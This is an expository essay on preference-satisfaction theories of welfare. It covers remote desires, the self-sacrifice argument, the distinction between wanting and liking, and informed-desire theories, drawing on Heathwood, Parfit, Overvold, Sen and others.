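# Preference satisfaction, welfare and whether people's preferences reflect their interests

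## What preferences, interests and welfare are

According to preference-satisfaction theories of welfare, which are common in both moral philosophy and economics, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. But suppose a woman who cannot sleep watches infomercials until two in the morning and ends up wanting a vacuum-powered haircutting machine more than anything else. She orders one, and the right model arrives on time and in working order, but by then she no longer wants it and puts it in a cupboard. The machine is borrowed from *The Problem of Defective Desires* by the philosopher Heathwood (2005), who thinks that wants stirred up by marketing typically end this way. The woman got what she asked for, but it is hard to name any way in which she is better off.

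A person's good may consist in getting what she wants, in which case the haircutting machine shows only that the theory needs careful wording. Or her good may consist in something else, of which her wants are a fallible sign. The answer matters to anyone who has to act for other people with little to go on except their choices and requests, such as a government deciding whether to build a road or a company that trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers.

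### Welfare, and three kinds of theory about it

Welfare, also called "well-being" or "interests", is what is good for a person herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value with the example of a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and may benefit the people who receive it, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Even if it is, saying so is different from saying that she acted well. Welfare can also be negative, since a life of unrelieved agony may be worse for the person than no life at all.

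Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists take welfare to be the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, weighed each pleasure by its intensity and duration. Preference theorists take welfare to be getting what one wants. They count a want as satisfied if the wanted thing happens, even if the person never learns of it. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

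All three kinds of theorist can agree that a woman is better off for having her friends, but they disagree about why. The hedonist says it is because she enjoys their company, the preference theorist because she wants to have them, and the objective-list theorist because friendship is good for her in itself. For most people, most of the time, all three explanations apply, so the debate often focuses on unusual cases in which only some of them do.

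### Constituting welfare and indicating it

People easily confuse two claims about preferences. The first is that satisfying them constitutes welfare. The second, the evidential view, is that preferences indicate what is good for someone, as a high thermometer reading indicates a fever without being one. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the first claim and quotes Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson's version of the second, on which preferences are reliable indicators if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. The evidential view leaves open what welfare consists of, so it is not a theory of welfare, and hedonists and objective list theorists can both accept it.

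Fumagalli notes that some economists treat "welfare" as a technical term for a person's ranking of the options. This avoids the issue by making it true by definition that she has more welfare when she gets what she ranks higher, but the definition gives nobody a reason to care whether she gets it.

Economics began with something like the evidential view and moved to the constitutive one. The philosophical background is in *Methods of Ethics*, where the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took up Thomas Hobbes's remark that a man calls whatever he desires good. Sidgwick limited this to things a man wants for their own sake and for himself, but he thought it still failed. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, and sometimes the thing itself disappoints, apart from any after-effects, like a "Dead Sea apple" that turns to ashes in the mouth. What a man desires is therefore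 only his "apparent good". Sidgwick then considered what a man would desire if he could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like. He granted that this was an intelligible account of a person's good, but he held back from it because a prediction about hypothetical desires contains no instruction to act, whereas common sense, as he saw it, treats one's own good as something reason directs one to pursue.

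In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, the Cambridge economist Pigou (1951) took welfare to consist in satisfactions, by which he meant states of consciousness. Economists need something they can measure, so he turned to desires, measured by the money a person would pay to avoid losing a given satisfaction. He acknowledged that payment reflects the strength of a desire, which is only loosely proportional to the satisfaction that follows when the desire is met. Choosing A over B shows only that the chooser *expects* more satisfaction from A. The measure also works only for small changes. Spending £2 on a little more of one good probably brings twice the satisfaction of spending £1 on a little more of another, but nobody supposes that a whole income of £1,000 brings only a thousand times the satisfaction of the last pound.

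Pigou's best illustration is a pair of undergraduates, alike in temperament, who make the same tour of the Continent, one sleeping in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels. Each is used to his circumstances. Pigou saw no reason to think that the rich one has a better time, and he added that a man can still prefer, at any given moment, to have more rather than less. Someone who treats preferences as evidence of welfare can accept both claims, because the preference for more is real but, once habit has set in, is little evidence that having more would make him better off.

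Later economists came to define utility in terms of preferences instead of states of mind. The economist Harsanyi traces this change in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. For Jevons in 1871, "utility" still measured happiness. From Pareto on, and especially after Hicks in 1939, a utility function was only a convenient mathematical representation of what a person prefers. Harsanyi says the change appealed to economists because it freed them from an outdated hedonistic psychology and let them work from choices, which anyone can observe, instead of happiness, which requires introspection. These are good reasons for a science to study preferences, but they do not show that welfare consists in satisfying them.

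Harsanyi made the philosophical claim that preferences determine welfare, whereas Pigou had used them to measure it. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* quotes Harsanyi's 1977 statement of this claim, which he called the principle of preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." *Individual preferences and social justice* describes the principle as still immensely influential in welfare economics, and as disturbing to anyone who thinks that comparisons of welfare need a non-subjective basis.

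Harsanyi counted only the preferences people would still have if they were fully informed, and hedonists have criticized this restriction. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that the reasoning that took him from actual to informed preferences, if followed through, leads to counting happiness instead. A well-informed person may prefer something purely out of concern for other people's welfare, and adding up preferences across a society then counts those people's welfare more than once.

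### The simplest theory, stated exactly

Heathwood's 2005 paper sets out the plainest version. Each satisfied intrinsic desire (a desire for a thing for its own sake) is good for the person in proportion to the strength of the desire. Each frustrated one is bad for her in the same proportion. Her welfare over a life, or a stretch of it, is the sum:

W = (total strength of satisfied intrinsic desires) − (total strength of frustrated intrinsic desires)

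Suppose Ana has three such desires, with invented strengths.

| What Ana wants | Strength | What happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write a novel | 8 | She writes it | +8 |
| To live near her sister | 5 | They live far apart | −5 |
| To win the town chess tournament | 3 | She wins | +3 |

Her total is 6. If she had given up the novel and moved to her sister's town, still winning at chess, it would have been −8 + 5 + 3 = 0, so the theory implies that she chose well. It also implies, less comfortably, that she would have scored 11 if she had never minded where her sister lived and her life had otherwise been the same. On this formula, losing a hopeless want of strength 5 does her as much good as gaining a satisfied one of the same strength.

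This calculation assumes that strengths of desire can be added. Pigou denied that satisfactions can be added. He held that we can say one satisfaction is greater than another, and even that one difference between satisfactions is greater than another, but that there are no numbers to sum. Anyone who adds up desires needs to answer the same objection. Some preference theorists instead ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. This can give a different result, since a person may prefer a life with fewer satisfied desires.

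Heathwood's version also counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it while she has what she desired. Under this condition, the haircutting machine adds nothing to its owner's total welfare, which is what most people would conclude.

Why only intrinsic desires? Heathwood's chapter offers the case of a woman who wants snow in the mountains, solely so that the skiing will be good on her trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel. The snow does nothing for her, though she wanted it and it came. Her desire for snow was instrumental, a desire for a means, and a theory that counted it would credit her with a benefit she never had. (If the trip had gone ahead, such a theory would have credited her twice, for the snow and again for the skiing.)

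Most preference theorists accept the restriction to intrinsic desires without much argument. Heathwood is less sure, and describes a father who hopes for straight As on his son's report card and gets them. This looks good for the father, yet he may want the grades only for what they will lead to. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral on the restriction, partly because it is hard to tell intrinsic desires from instrumental ones and partly because there may be no instrumental desires at all.

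### Which preferences?

A person's "preference" can mean several things, as one of Harsanyi's examples shows. Ron has pneumonia. Drug A would cure him, but he wrongly believes that drug B is better. If he asks for B, that is his stated preference. If he is offered both and takes B, that is his revealed preference. What he says and what he chooses are both evidence of his actual preference, the one he in fact has.

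People's behaviour can be a misleading guide to their preferences. Harsanyi mentions people with compulsions who wash their hands dozens of times a day. An observer who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would conclude that they love washing their hands. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting. A person wants something in the behavioural sense if she is disposed, for whatever reason, to act so as to get it. She wants it in the other sense if she is genuinely attracted to it, and she can have the disposition without the attraction. On Heathwood's view, genuine attraction is what matters to welfare, but choices by themselves reveal only the disposition.

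Ron's informed preference is for A. Fumagalli defines informed preferences as those a person can form with accurate information and careful judgement about their options. They may still be somewhat incomplete and even partly inconsistent. Ron could probably form one after talking to a competent doctor. An ideal preference is what he would want with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Authors use these terms differently. Harsanyi says "informed" but requires *all* the relevant information and full use of it, which in Fumagalli's terms is an ideal preference. The simple theory in the previous section counts actual preferences, and the drug case is one reason why many of its sympathisers now count some kind of corrected preference instead.

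### Reasons for holding the view

The theory readily explains why different things are good for different people. A month alone in a mountain hut can be the best part of one person's year and make another miserable, and the obvious explanation is that only one of them wanted it. Heathwood points out that nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they seem good for everyone. If a rare person truly has no interest in them, he thinks it at least as plausible that they do her no good as that they benefit her anyway. Peter Railton's closely related idea is that something can be good for a person only if it could attract her, at least if she were rational and aware. The variation in what is good for people counts against objective-list theories more than against hedonism, since people also differ in what they enjoy.

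Preference theorists argue against hedonism using the experience machine, a thought experiment Robert Nozick proposed in 1974. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most valued for the rest of your life, and you would not know that you were on it. You might believe you were writing a great novel, for example. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, and most readers have agreed, but the mistake is hard to explain if welfare is pleasure. A preference theorist can easily explain it by saying that you wanted to write a novel and haven't written one. Harsanyi makes the same point when he says that people do not want to live in a fool's paradise.

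This argument is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hedonist reply that the intuition is a useful habit, because people who care about real activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly. An objective-list theory also gives the right answer about the novel. Preference theory implies that the machine is bad only for people who want more than experiences. If someone informed and sincere wanted nothing else, the theory would imply that she should be plugged in.

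Deference is probably the consideration that moves most people. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) imagines someone whose life is full of the friendship, truth and solitude she wants, and who thinks it is a good life. He says it would be arrogant for a hedonist to tell her that her life has too little pleasure to be good. Harsanyi gives a real case, borrowed from James Griffin. During his last and very painful illness, Freud refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. It would be presumptuous to insist that he was wrong about his own good.

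Deferring to Freud can mean two things, though. One is not forcing morphine on him, which even someone who holds an objective list theory can firmly support, since a theory of welfare does not by itself license interference. The other is accepting that clarity was better for Freud because he wanted it, and the preference theorist needs this stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to it that goes back to Aristotle: people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, not the other way round. If that is right, the desire follows a judgement about what is good and cannot be what makes it good. The objection does not affect the evidential view, which claims only that what people want is often a good guide to what is good for them.

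Heathwood argues for the constitutive claim more gradually. He starts from the view, which almost everyone accepts, that getting what you want is one of the things that are good for you. He then supposes that it is the only one and looks for counterexamples. He accepts that the argument is only as strong as the theory's answers to them.

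## Desires that do not seem to benefit the person who has them

The simple theory in the previous section counts every intrinsic desire, whatever it is for. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. Parfit feels for him and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and when the stranger later recovers, Parfit never hears of it. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which Parfit thought implausible.

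It is hard to believe that an event that never affects Parfit raises his welfare, even if he would no doubt have been pleased to hear of it. Requiring that a person still have the desire when it is satisfied would rule out this case only if Parfit soon forgot the stranger, and he might go on hoping for years. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, repeats an even purer case from Shelly Kagan, in which someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, traces the difficulty to the range of things people want. Some of them, like one's own achievements, plausibly bear on one's welfare, while others seem unrelated to it.

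### Remote desires

An obvious response is to count only desires about oneself. Overvold (1980) made this idea precise in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, proposing that an outcome bears on a person's self-interest only if she must exist at the time it obtains. A woman's wish to climb Mont Blanc passes this test because she must exist to climb it. Parfit's wish fails because the stranger could recover even if Parfit were dead. The test also excludes everything that happens after a person's death. Overvold welcomed this result, since he found it hard to see how such events could add to anyone's self-interest.

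Overvold's test also excludes a fan's desire for his football team to win, since the team can win whether or not he is alive. Heathwood points out that some people hope for their team to win as intently as they hope for anything about themselves, and it seems wrong to say that the win does them no good. The same goes for a devoted parent who wants her children to do well and sees them do well. Overvold replied that the win may cause the fan to be happy, and that his desire to be happy passes the test. But the fan spent the season wanting his team to win, and if only his happiness counted, a convincing false report of a win would do him as much good as a real one. Preference theorists who use the experience machine against hedonists cannot easily accept that.

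The restriction also lets in some desires that it should keep out. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* describes someone who wants to help another person learn to ride a bike and buys the bike at considerable cost to himself. His desire is that *he* should help, so it counts as about him. It seems odd to conclude that satisfying it does him as much good as satisfying an equally strong desire for something of his own.

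Perhaps there is nothing special about desires for other people, and Parfit fails to benefit simply because he never finds out. If he had learned that the stranger was well, it would be much more plausible that he was better off. Forrester adds the case of an author under a repressive regime who wants nothing more than to have his manuscript published and read. A friend smuggles it abroad, where it comes out to great acclaim, but word of this never gets back to him. Forrester thinks that the author does not benefit either, although the desire is about his own life in any ordinary sense, and that the same explanation covers both men. (On Overvold's exact test the author's desire would not count, since a book can come out after its author is dead. The case tells against looser versions of the restriction.)

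Heathwood proposed in 2006 that a person benefits if she believes that she has what she wants, whether or not she actually has it. Forrester objects that the easiest way to improve one's life would then often be to deceive oneself. He requires that the person actually have what she wants and be consciously aware of having it while she still wants it. To show that satisfaction without awareness is not enough, he imagines someone who has everything she wants but believes that she has none of it, and is miserable every day. A theory that ignores awareness implies that she is perfectly well off.

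The standard objection is the case of an undiscovered affair. A man is strongly averse to his wife's having an affair. She has one, but he never finds out, and it never affects anything else he cares about. Many people think that the affair harms him anyway, but it does not if only a person's beliefs matter. Forrester's version handles the case better, because a man whose wife is unfaithful cannot be aware that she is faithful, and so he loses a benefit. This may not be enough if betrayal is more than the absence of something good. The case of the author raises a similar doubt. A second author might be just as ignorant of what became of his work, but have a friend who burned the manuscript. If the first author's life went better than the second's, awareness cannot be necessary for a satisfied desire to benefit someone. Forrester concedes that intuition alone will not settle such cases.

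Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, accepts the verdict that Parfit rejected and defends a theory with no restriction on which desires count. After rejecting several other replies, Lukas gives his own, "I bite the bullet", which he calls obvious but widely overlooked. In the case of the stranger, this is less outrageous than it sounds, because one hope among thousands would add only a little to Parfit's welfare, and people are not good at telling a very small benefit from none. The reply is harder to defend when the remote desire is strong. Forrester imagines a deranged physicist who deeply wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime and runs experiments to try to make it so. If the number is prime, an unrestricted theory implies that he benefits greatly, though no one could ever know it. That seems a worse result than anything the awareness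 requirement implies about the author or the deceived husband.

### The self-sacrifice argument

Unlike Parfit's hope for the stranger, some desires for other people's good require sacrifice, and Overvold thought that these raise a deeper problem. He describes a man who wants more than anything else for his four sons to attend a very expensive private college. The man's only real asset is a huge life insurance policy. After considering his options carefully, he kills himself in a way that looks like an accident. The sons complete their education and go on to have happy lives.

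This looks like an extreme case of self-sacrifice. Overvold's target was the view that a person's interest lies in what she would most want to do if she had full information, and he argued that on this view it is not a sacrifice at all:

1. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary, and the agent knows what it will cost her.
2. If an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do.
3. If an informed agent most wants to do something, then, on the theory, it is what is best for her.
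4. So an act that is both voluntary and informed is best for the agent.
5. An act that is best for the agent is not a sacrifice.
6. So self-sacrifice is impossible.

The argument does not depend on anything specific to the father, so if it works it rules out every case of self-sacrifice. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) lists about ten philosophers and economists who made the same or a similar charge. Richard Brandt, who had once held the theory that Overvold attacked, came to agree with him.

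Premises 1 and 5 mostly spell out what self-sacrifice means. Someone might doubt premise 5 by pointing to a woman who gives to charity knowing that she would feel terrible guilt if she didn't. Heathwood answers that if giving leaves her better off, she has made no sacrifice, though she may still deserve praise. That leaves premises 2 and 3 to consider.

Overvold's own solution was to add the restriction described above to the theory behind premise 3. The sons could go to college even if their father did not exist, so his desire that they go no longer counts, and his remaining desires favour staying alive. But anyone who accepts this restriction must say that the fan and the devoted parent get no benefit from the things they care about most.

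Heathwood rejects premise 3 without restricting which desires count. He distinguishes asking a person which whole life she prefers from adding up the satisfactions and frustrations within each life. Only the first method guarantees that whatever an informed person most wants is best for her. The following example uses invented strengths for the desires involved in the father's choice.

| | He dies and his sons go to college | He lives and they do not |
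|---|---|---|
| His desire that they go (strength 50) | +50 | −50 |
| His desire to stay alive (strength 20) | −20 | +20 |
| Later desires that he satisfies | 0 | +200 |
| Later desires that he frustrates | 0 | −70 |
| **Total** | **30** | **100** |

On the desires he has at the time of the choice, which are the first two rows, dying comes out ahead by 30 to −30. That is why he chooses it. Over his whole life, however, he would have been far better off alive. So he knowingly and voluntarily chose what was worse for him, which is just what self-sacrifice is. (If a desire had to be satisfied while the person was alive to know of it, he would get nothing for the college places, and the sacrifice would be larger still.)

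Heathwood thinks a fully informed father could foresee the 200 points of later satisfaction and still not want to live. People can know vividly that they will be glad to have gone to the dentist and still not want to go. This is not always weakness. Heathwood imagines a good Samaritan who must choose between two futures. In one, she lives in decadence, wanting nothing else, and everyone else is miserable. In the other, everyone else flourishes while she toils and hates it, and by then she no longer cares whether they flourish. She chooses the second, though she can see that the first would satisfy far more of her desires.

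Heathwood's reply is a good answer to Overvold, but it assumes that strengths of desire can be added up. Theorists who ask only which whole life a person most wants do not need this assumption.

The reply also works best where the loss comes later. Suppose Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right, and the rest of her life will be the same either way. If she stays all evening of her own free will, she presumably wants to be there more than she wants to be dancing, and it seems to follow that she had the better evening. Heathwood replies that we should compare her desires at the soup kitchen with the desires she would have had at the disco, such as to be hearing that song or dancing with that person, and not with her desire to be dancing while she is at the soup kitchen. Her desires at the disco might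 easily have been stronger. If we stipulate that they would not have been, and that she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he doubts that she sacrificed anything.

*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* finds this incomplete. Someone who spends a fine day handing out leaflets about air pollution instead of lying in the park feels that she is acting against what she most wants right now. She does not feel that she is following her strongest present desire and frustrating her future desires, or those she would have had if she had gone to the park. If she is right that she is acting against her strongest present desire, the problem is with premise 2.

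### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen questioned the link between choosing and wanting in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977), which accused his profession of "definitional egoism". If economists define a person's interests by her choices, she will appear to pursue her own interests whatever she does. Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others can lead someone to act. In sympathy, other people's fortunes affect her own welfare, as when knowing that someone is being tortured makes her sick. In commitment, she doesn't feel any worse off, but she thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. A person who acts from commitment may choose an option she believes is worse for her than another she could have had.

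Sen illustrated this with two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first is annoyed. Asked which he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. But his annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, and that he wanted the large one.

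Parfit's hope for the stranger is closer to sympathy, and the leafleter's motive is closer to commitment. A record of what each person chose does not distinguish the two motives, and neither does Overvold's argument. Overvold says in a note that he uses "want" to cover any motive, so someone who acts from duty wants to do his duty. This makes premise 2 true, but only because wanting something no longer implies finding it appealing.

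### Being disposed and being attracted

The missing piece is the difference, described in the previous section, between being disposed to get something and being attracted to it. Heathwood illustrates it with a story from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling badly wants to go out and smell the country air. Then a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance, and with a sinking heart he goes to spend the afternoon with the man. He says afterwards that he didn't want to visit him at all. A sceptic might answer that he was free to go for his walk, so he must have wanted to visit more. Both remarks sound true, and both can be true if "want" has two meanings.

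The sceptic uses "want" in the behavioural sense, in which a person wants to do whatever she does voluntarily, and the strength of a want depends on which things she would choose over others. Gosling uses it to mean attraction. A person can do things that do not attract her at all, and the strength of an attraction is how much the thing appeals to her.

If Heathwood is right that only attractions matter to welfare, premise 2 of the self-sacrifice argument is true only of behavioural desires, and premise 3 is plausible only for attractions, so no one kind of desire supports both premises. In Heathwood's own example, two friends both crave the last slice of pizza, and one of them says that she is full. She still prefers that her friend had it, but that prospect never appealed to her, whereas the pizza did. Her behavioural desire was satisfied, but her attraction to the pizza, the kind of desire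 that matters to welfare on Heathwood's view, was not.

Heathwood admits that, in real cases, most people would take some pleasure in a friend's enjoyment and would feel bad about grabbing the slice. When these feelings are strong enough, giving it away may be better for the giver, which he thinks is the right result. His view also has an advantage over simply excluding altruistic or moral desires, because it implies that the devoted parent, who is delighted when her children do well, benefits from their success, while someone who does a duty grudgingly doesn't benefit from doing it.

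The distinction between behavioural desires and attractions helps most with compulsion. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees to be off. He isn't trying to hear music or news, and he gets nothing out of turning the radios on. A theory that counts behavioural desires implies that each radio he turns on makes his life a little better, while a theory that counts only attractions implies that he doesn't benefit.

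Parfit had a more troubling case, which he aimed at the theory that adds up satisfactions. He offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire itself is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if you did not satisfy it within an hour. The drug has no pleasant effects either. But Parfit will give you ample supplies, so you will satisfy a very strong desire every day for the rest of your life. If that desire has a strength of 10, the theory adds 3,650 points a year over and above leap days, and hardly anyone would accept the offer. Heathwood's summative reply to Overvold leads straight into this difficulty, as he acknowledges. (Others have appealed instead to whether people want to have the desire, or to what they want for their lives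 as a whole, which a later section takes up.)

Heathwood answers that the drug, as Parfit describes it, doesn't appeal to the addict, who is in much the same position as the man with the radios. If the drug did appeal to him each morning, and he went on liking how it made him feel, Heathwood accepts that he would benefit, even if he wished he didn't have the addiction. Parfit's example leaves out the illness, the rising doses, the worry about supply and the damage to the rest of life that make real addictions so bad. Without these, Heathwood thinks, the case is more like introducing someone to a new food that he comes to love.

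This answer doesn't fit very well with the addict's excellent reason to take the drug, which is to avoid the pain he will feel if he doesn't. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* helps here by distinguishing desires that involve attraction from those that involve aversion. Most people are strongly averse to being covered in ants, but they are not excited about being free of them on an ordinary walk to work. Frustrating their desire not to be covered in ants would be very bad for them, but satisfying it does almost nothing for them. The paper concludes that getting what attracts us is good for us and missing it is not bad, whereas getting what we are averse to is bad for us and avoiding it is not good. If the addict's desire each morning is mainly an aversion to withdrawal, then satisfying it only keeps him from getting worse, and Parfit's offer exposes him to a new harm without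 benefiting him.

This would change the arithmetic of the simple theory. In the previous section, Ana lost 5 points because she lived far from her sister. She should lose those points if she hated the distance, not if she would have loved to live nearby but didn't mind living far away.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Heathwood finds some support for his distinction in the work of the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that the brain can produce "wanting" without "liking". Berridge's evidence comes largely from rats and mice. He infers liking from how the animals' faces react to a taste, such as whether they lick their lips. He infers wanting from how readily they seek a reward and how hard they work for it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop seeking food and will starve if nobody feeds them, yet they react to sugar on the tongue as other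 rats do. A drug that boosts dopamine can make rats work much harder for sugar when they meet a cue for it, but they show no more sign of liking it when they get it. Berridge thinks this helps explain addiction, in which people may want a drug more and more while liking it no better. Heathwood suggests that preference theorists should count only the desires involved in liking.

These findings make it credible that addicts like Parfit's exist, and that a strong drive to get something can be a poor guide to how much a person enjoys having it. But they fit Heathwood's distinction only loosely. Liking, as Berridge measures it, is a reaction to something already in the animal's mouth, whereas a person can be attracted to a holiday six months away. Berridge's "wanting" is a pull triggered by cues. Gosling felt no such pull toward his depressed acquaintance but went because he thought he should,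 which is a different kind of behavioural desire. Craving is also hard to classify. An addict may find the next dose intensely appealing until he takes it, and then get little from it. By Heathwood's description he was attracted to the drug, but he may not have liked it in Berridge's sense. Experiments on rats could show at most that the two states are distinct, not which of them matters to welfare.

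### Objections to the distinction

*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* gives several reasons for doubt. One is that the same desire can begin as an attraction, turn into mere habit and later become an attraction again. This suggests that there is only one kind of desire, with both a motivating side and a felt side. Heathwood can largely grant this. He says he would be content with a single state that has two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its emotional force, as long as either can be zero. His theory would then count only the emotional force.

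Depression is a more serious problem for Heathwood's view. People with anhedonia lose much of their capacity for enthusiasm or pleasure. Someone with a mild form may still want to finish her degree and keep up with her friends, and may do both, without either exciting her. Heathwood's view implies that these successes do her little or no good, which seems harsh. He could reply that appeal comes in degrees and that she probably feels some. But his theory still implies that the less appeal she feels, the less she benefits, however much she cares about her friends by any other standard.

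The paper's alternative is to keep a single notion of desire and deny that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. It cites a severely depressed man who underwent electroshock therapy in the hope of attending his son's wedding. On the day, he could not get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart. It would be perverse to tell him that he hadn't really wanted to go. If a strong desire can fail to move someone, a weak one can presumably move someone more than its strength would suggest. The leafleter may want to be in the park more than she wants to hand out leaflets, yet act on the weaker desire. This would explain why she feels that she is giving something up, without implying that the depressed student gets nothing from her degree. The proposal is less helpful with the man with the radios, because his compulsion would still count as a desire, if only a weak one, and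 turning on the radio would still do him a little good.

Heathwood raises another objection himself, about a being that pursues goals but finds nothing appealing. If it tries to win a game of chess and succeeds, it seems better off than if it had lost. He thinks that readers who agree are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things underneath. A being that truly found nothing appealing would win the way IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did, and wouldn't mind losing. Heathwood concludes that nothing can benefit such a being, except in the sense in which an oil change is good for a car. This is consistent with what he says about the radios, but anyone who already thinks that achieving one's goals is valuable in itself will take it as a reason to reject his theory.

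Finally, people can be eager to make a sacrifice, as a mother may be when she gives up her life to save her children from terrible harm. Attraction alone cannot explain why her act is a sacrifice, so Heathwood must also count all the satisfactions that the rest of her life would have brought. He says that the two replies can be combined. Even together, they do not explain the case of the stranger, because Parfit's sympathy was real and the thought of the man's recovery appealed to him as much as many things he wanted for himself. Heathwood accepts that remote desires need a separate solution, and his is to require that the person believe she has got what she wanted.

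## Mistaken desires and what a person would want if informed

A person can want something for its own sake, and find it very appealing, yet be mistaken about whether it is good for them. Heathwood imagines badly wanting a slice of the cherry pie in front of him, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would clearly be against his interests. But his desire is intrinsic and an attraction rather than a compulsion, so the simple theory seems to count eating the pie as a benefit.

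Many preference theorists respond by changing which desires count. On the informed-desire theory, it is good for a person to get what she would want if she knew, and vividly appreciated, all the facts except facts about value. Including facts about what is good for her would make the theory circular. If Heathwood had known what the cherries would do to him, he probably would not have wanted the pie, so on this theory eating it does not benefit him.

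Heathwood responds by keeping the simple theory and distinguishing what is good for someone in itself from what is good for him once we include all the effects. Suppose someone's craving for a pie has a strength of 6, and his desires to feel well and to go hiking the next day have a combined strength of 14. If he eats the pie, he satisfies the craving and frustrates the other two desires, for a total of 6 − 14 = −8. If he leaves it, the total is −6 + 14 = 8. The theory implies that eating the pie is much worse for him, even though satisfying the craving is good in itself.

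In his 2005 paper, Heathwood tests whether satisfying a mistaken desire is good in itself. He imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. He then compares how the next few minutes would go if he drank and if he didn't, before any illness sets in. Those minutes go better if he drinks, because otherwise he would have a parched throat and be longing for water. Drinking is a bad choice only because of what comes later.

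This answer also works for mistakes that don't come from ignorance. Heathwood imagines that he knows he needs a tooth drilled but still wants to avoid the dentist. More information would not help him, so an informed-desire theorist needs a further condition, such as freedom from weakness of will. The simple theory doesn't need one, because the toothache and the meals he can't eat will frustrate more of his desires than the drill would. The theory also implies that he would do better to skip the appointment if he were going to die straight after it, which seems right.

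The informed-desire theory gives the right result about the pie only if knowledge would remove the craving, but plenty of smokers know what cigarettes do and crave them anyway. Its supporters can reply that what matters is which option an informed person would prefer on balance, since a man may still crave the pie while preferring to leave it. This is a good reply, but it brings the two answers closer together, because he would presumably reach that preference by weighing the taste of the pie against the sickness, and the taste would still count in favour of eating it.

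Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things that would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes having no desire for pineapple although he would love it if he tasted it. The informed-desire theory easily explains why pineapple would benefit him. The simple theory can explain it too, because on Heathwood's version the desire that matters is the one he would have for the taste while eating the pineapple.

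The theories differ more clearly when nobody ever discovers the mistake and it does no further damage. Suppose a man spends forty years looking after a bone that he believes is a saint's but is really a sheep's. His desire to look after a saint's relic goes unsatisfied, but he has also come to love looking after this particular bone for its own sake, though he would stop at once if he learned the truth. The simple theory implies that satisfying this second desire benefits him every day, while the informed-desire theory implies that it does not. Anyone who thinks that the experience machine is bad for its users will probably prefer the informed-desire theory here, but would then have to accept that forty years of contented work, which he wanted to do and did, were in themselves no good to him.

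### What "informed" has come to mean

Supporters of the informed-desire theory have disagreed about how much a person has to know. Sobel traces the approach partly to John Stuart Mill's appeal to competent judges. On Mill's view, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one contributes more to her welfare. Sidgwick required a "perfect forecast" of what having a thing would be like, described in the first section, rather than past acquaintance with it. He also required the person to regard the thing as something she could bring about by her own action.

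In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied the idea to a whole life. He held that a person's good depends on the long-term plan she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. She looks for the plan that would best realize her more fundamental desires, so a passing desire for pie matters only if it fits the plan.

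Richard Brandt, in 1979, was more concerned with eliminating desires than with choosing among plans. He proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person exposes her desires to relevant information and sees which of them survive. David Velleman objected that facts are not the only things that improve people's desires. Bruckner (2016) reports in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* that Velleman thought the surviving desires were unlikely to be exactly the ones we have no interest in criticizing. For example, a man who has been petty all his life may know every relevant fact about his grudges and still have them.

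James Griffin wrote in 1986 of fully appreciating the nature of all the possible objects of desire, which covers the things a person has never thought of wanting as well as those she already wants. Peter Railton, in the same year, asked for still more. His informed person has full and vivid knowledge of herself as well as of her circumstances, makes no errors of reasoning and never fails to take the means to her ends. (Bruckner points out that Railton, in a footnote, distinguished the result from a person's welfare, though many philosophers have used it as an account of welfare.)

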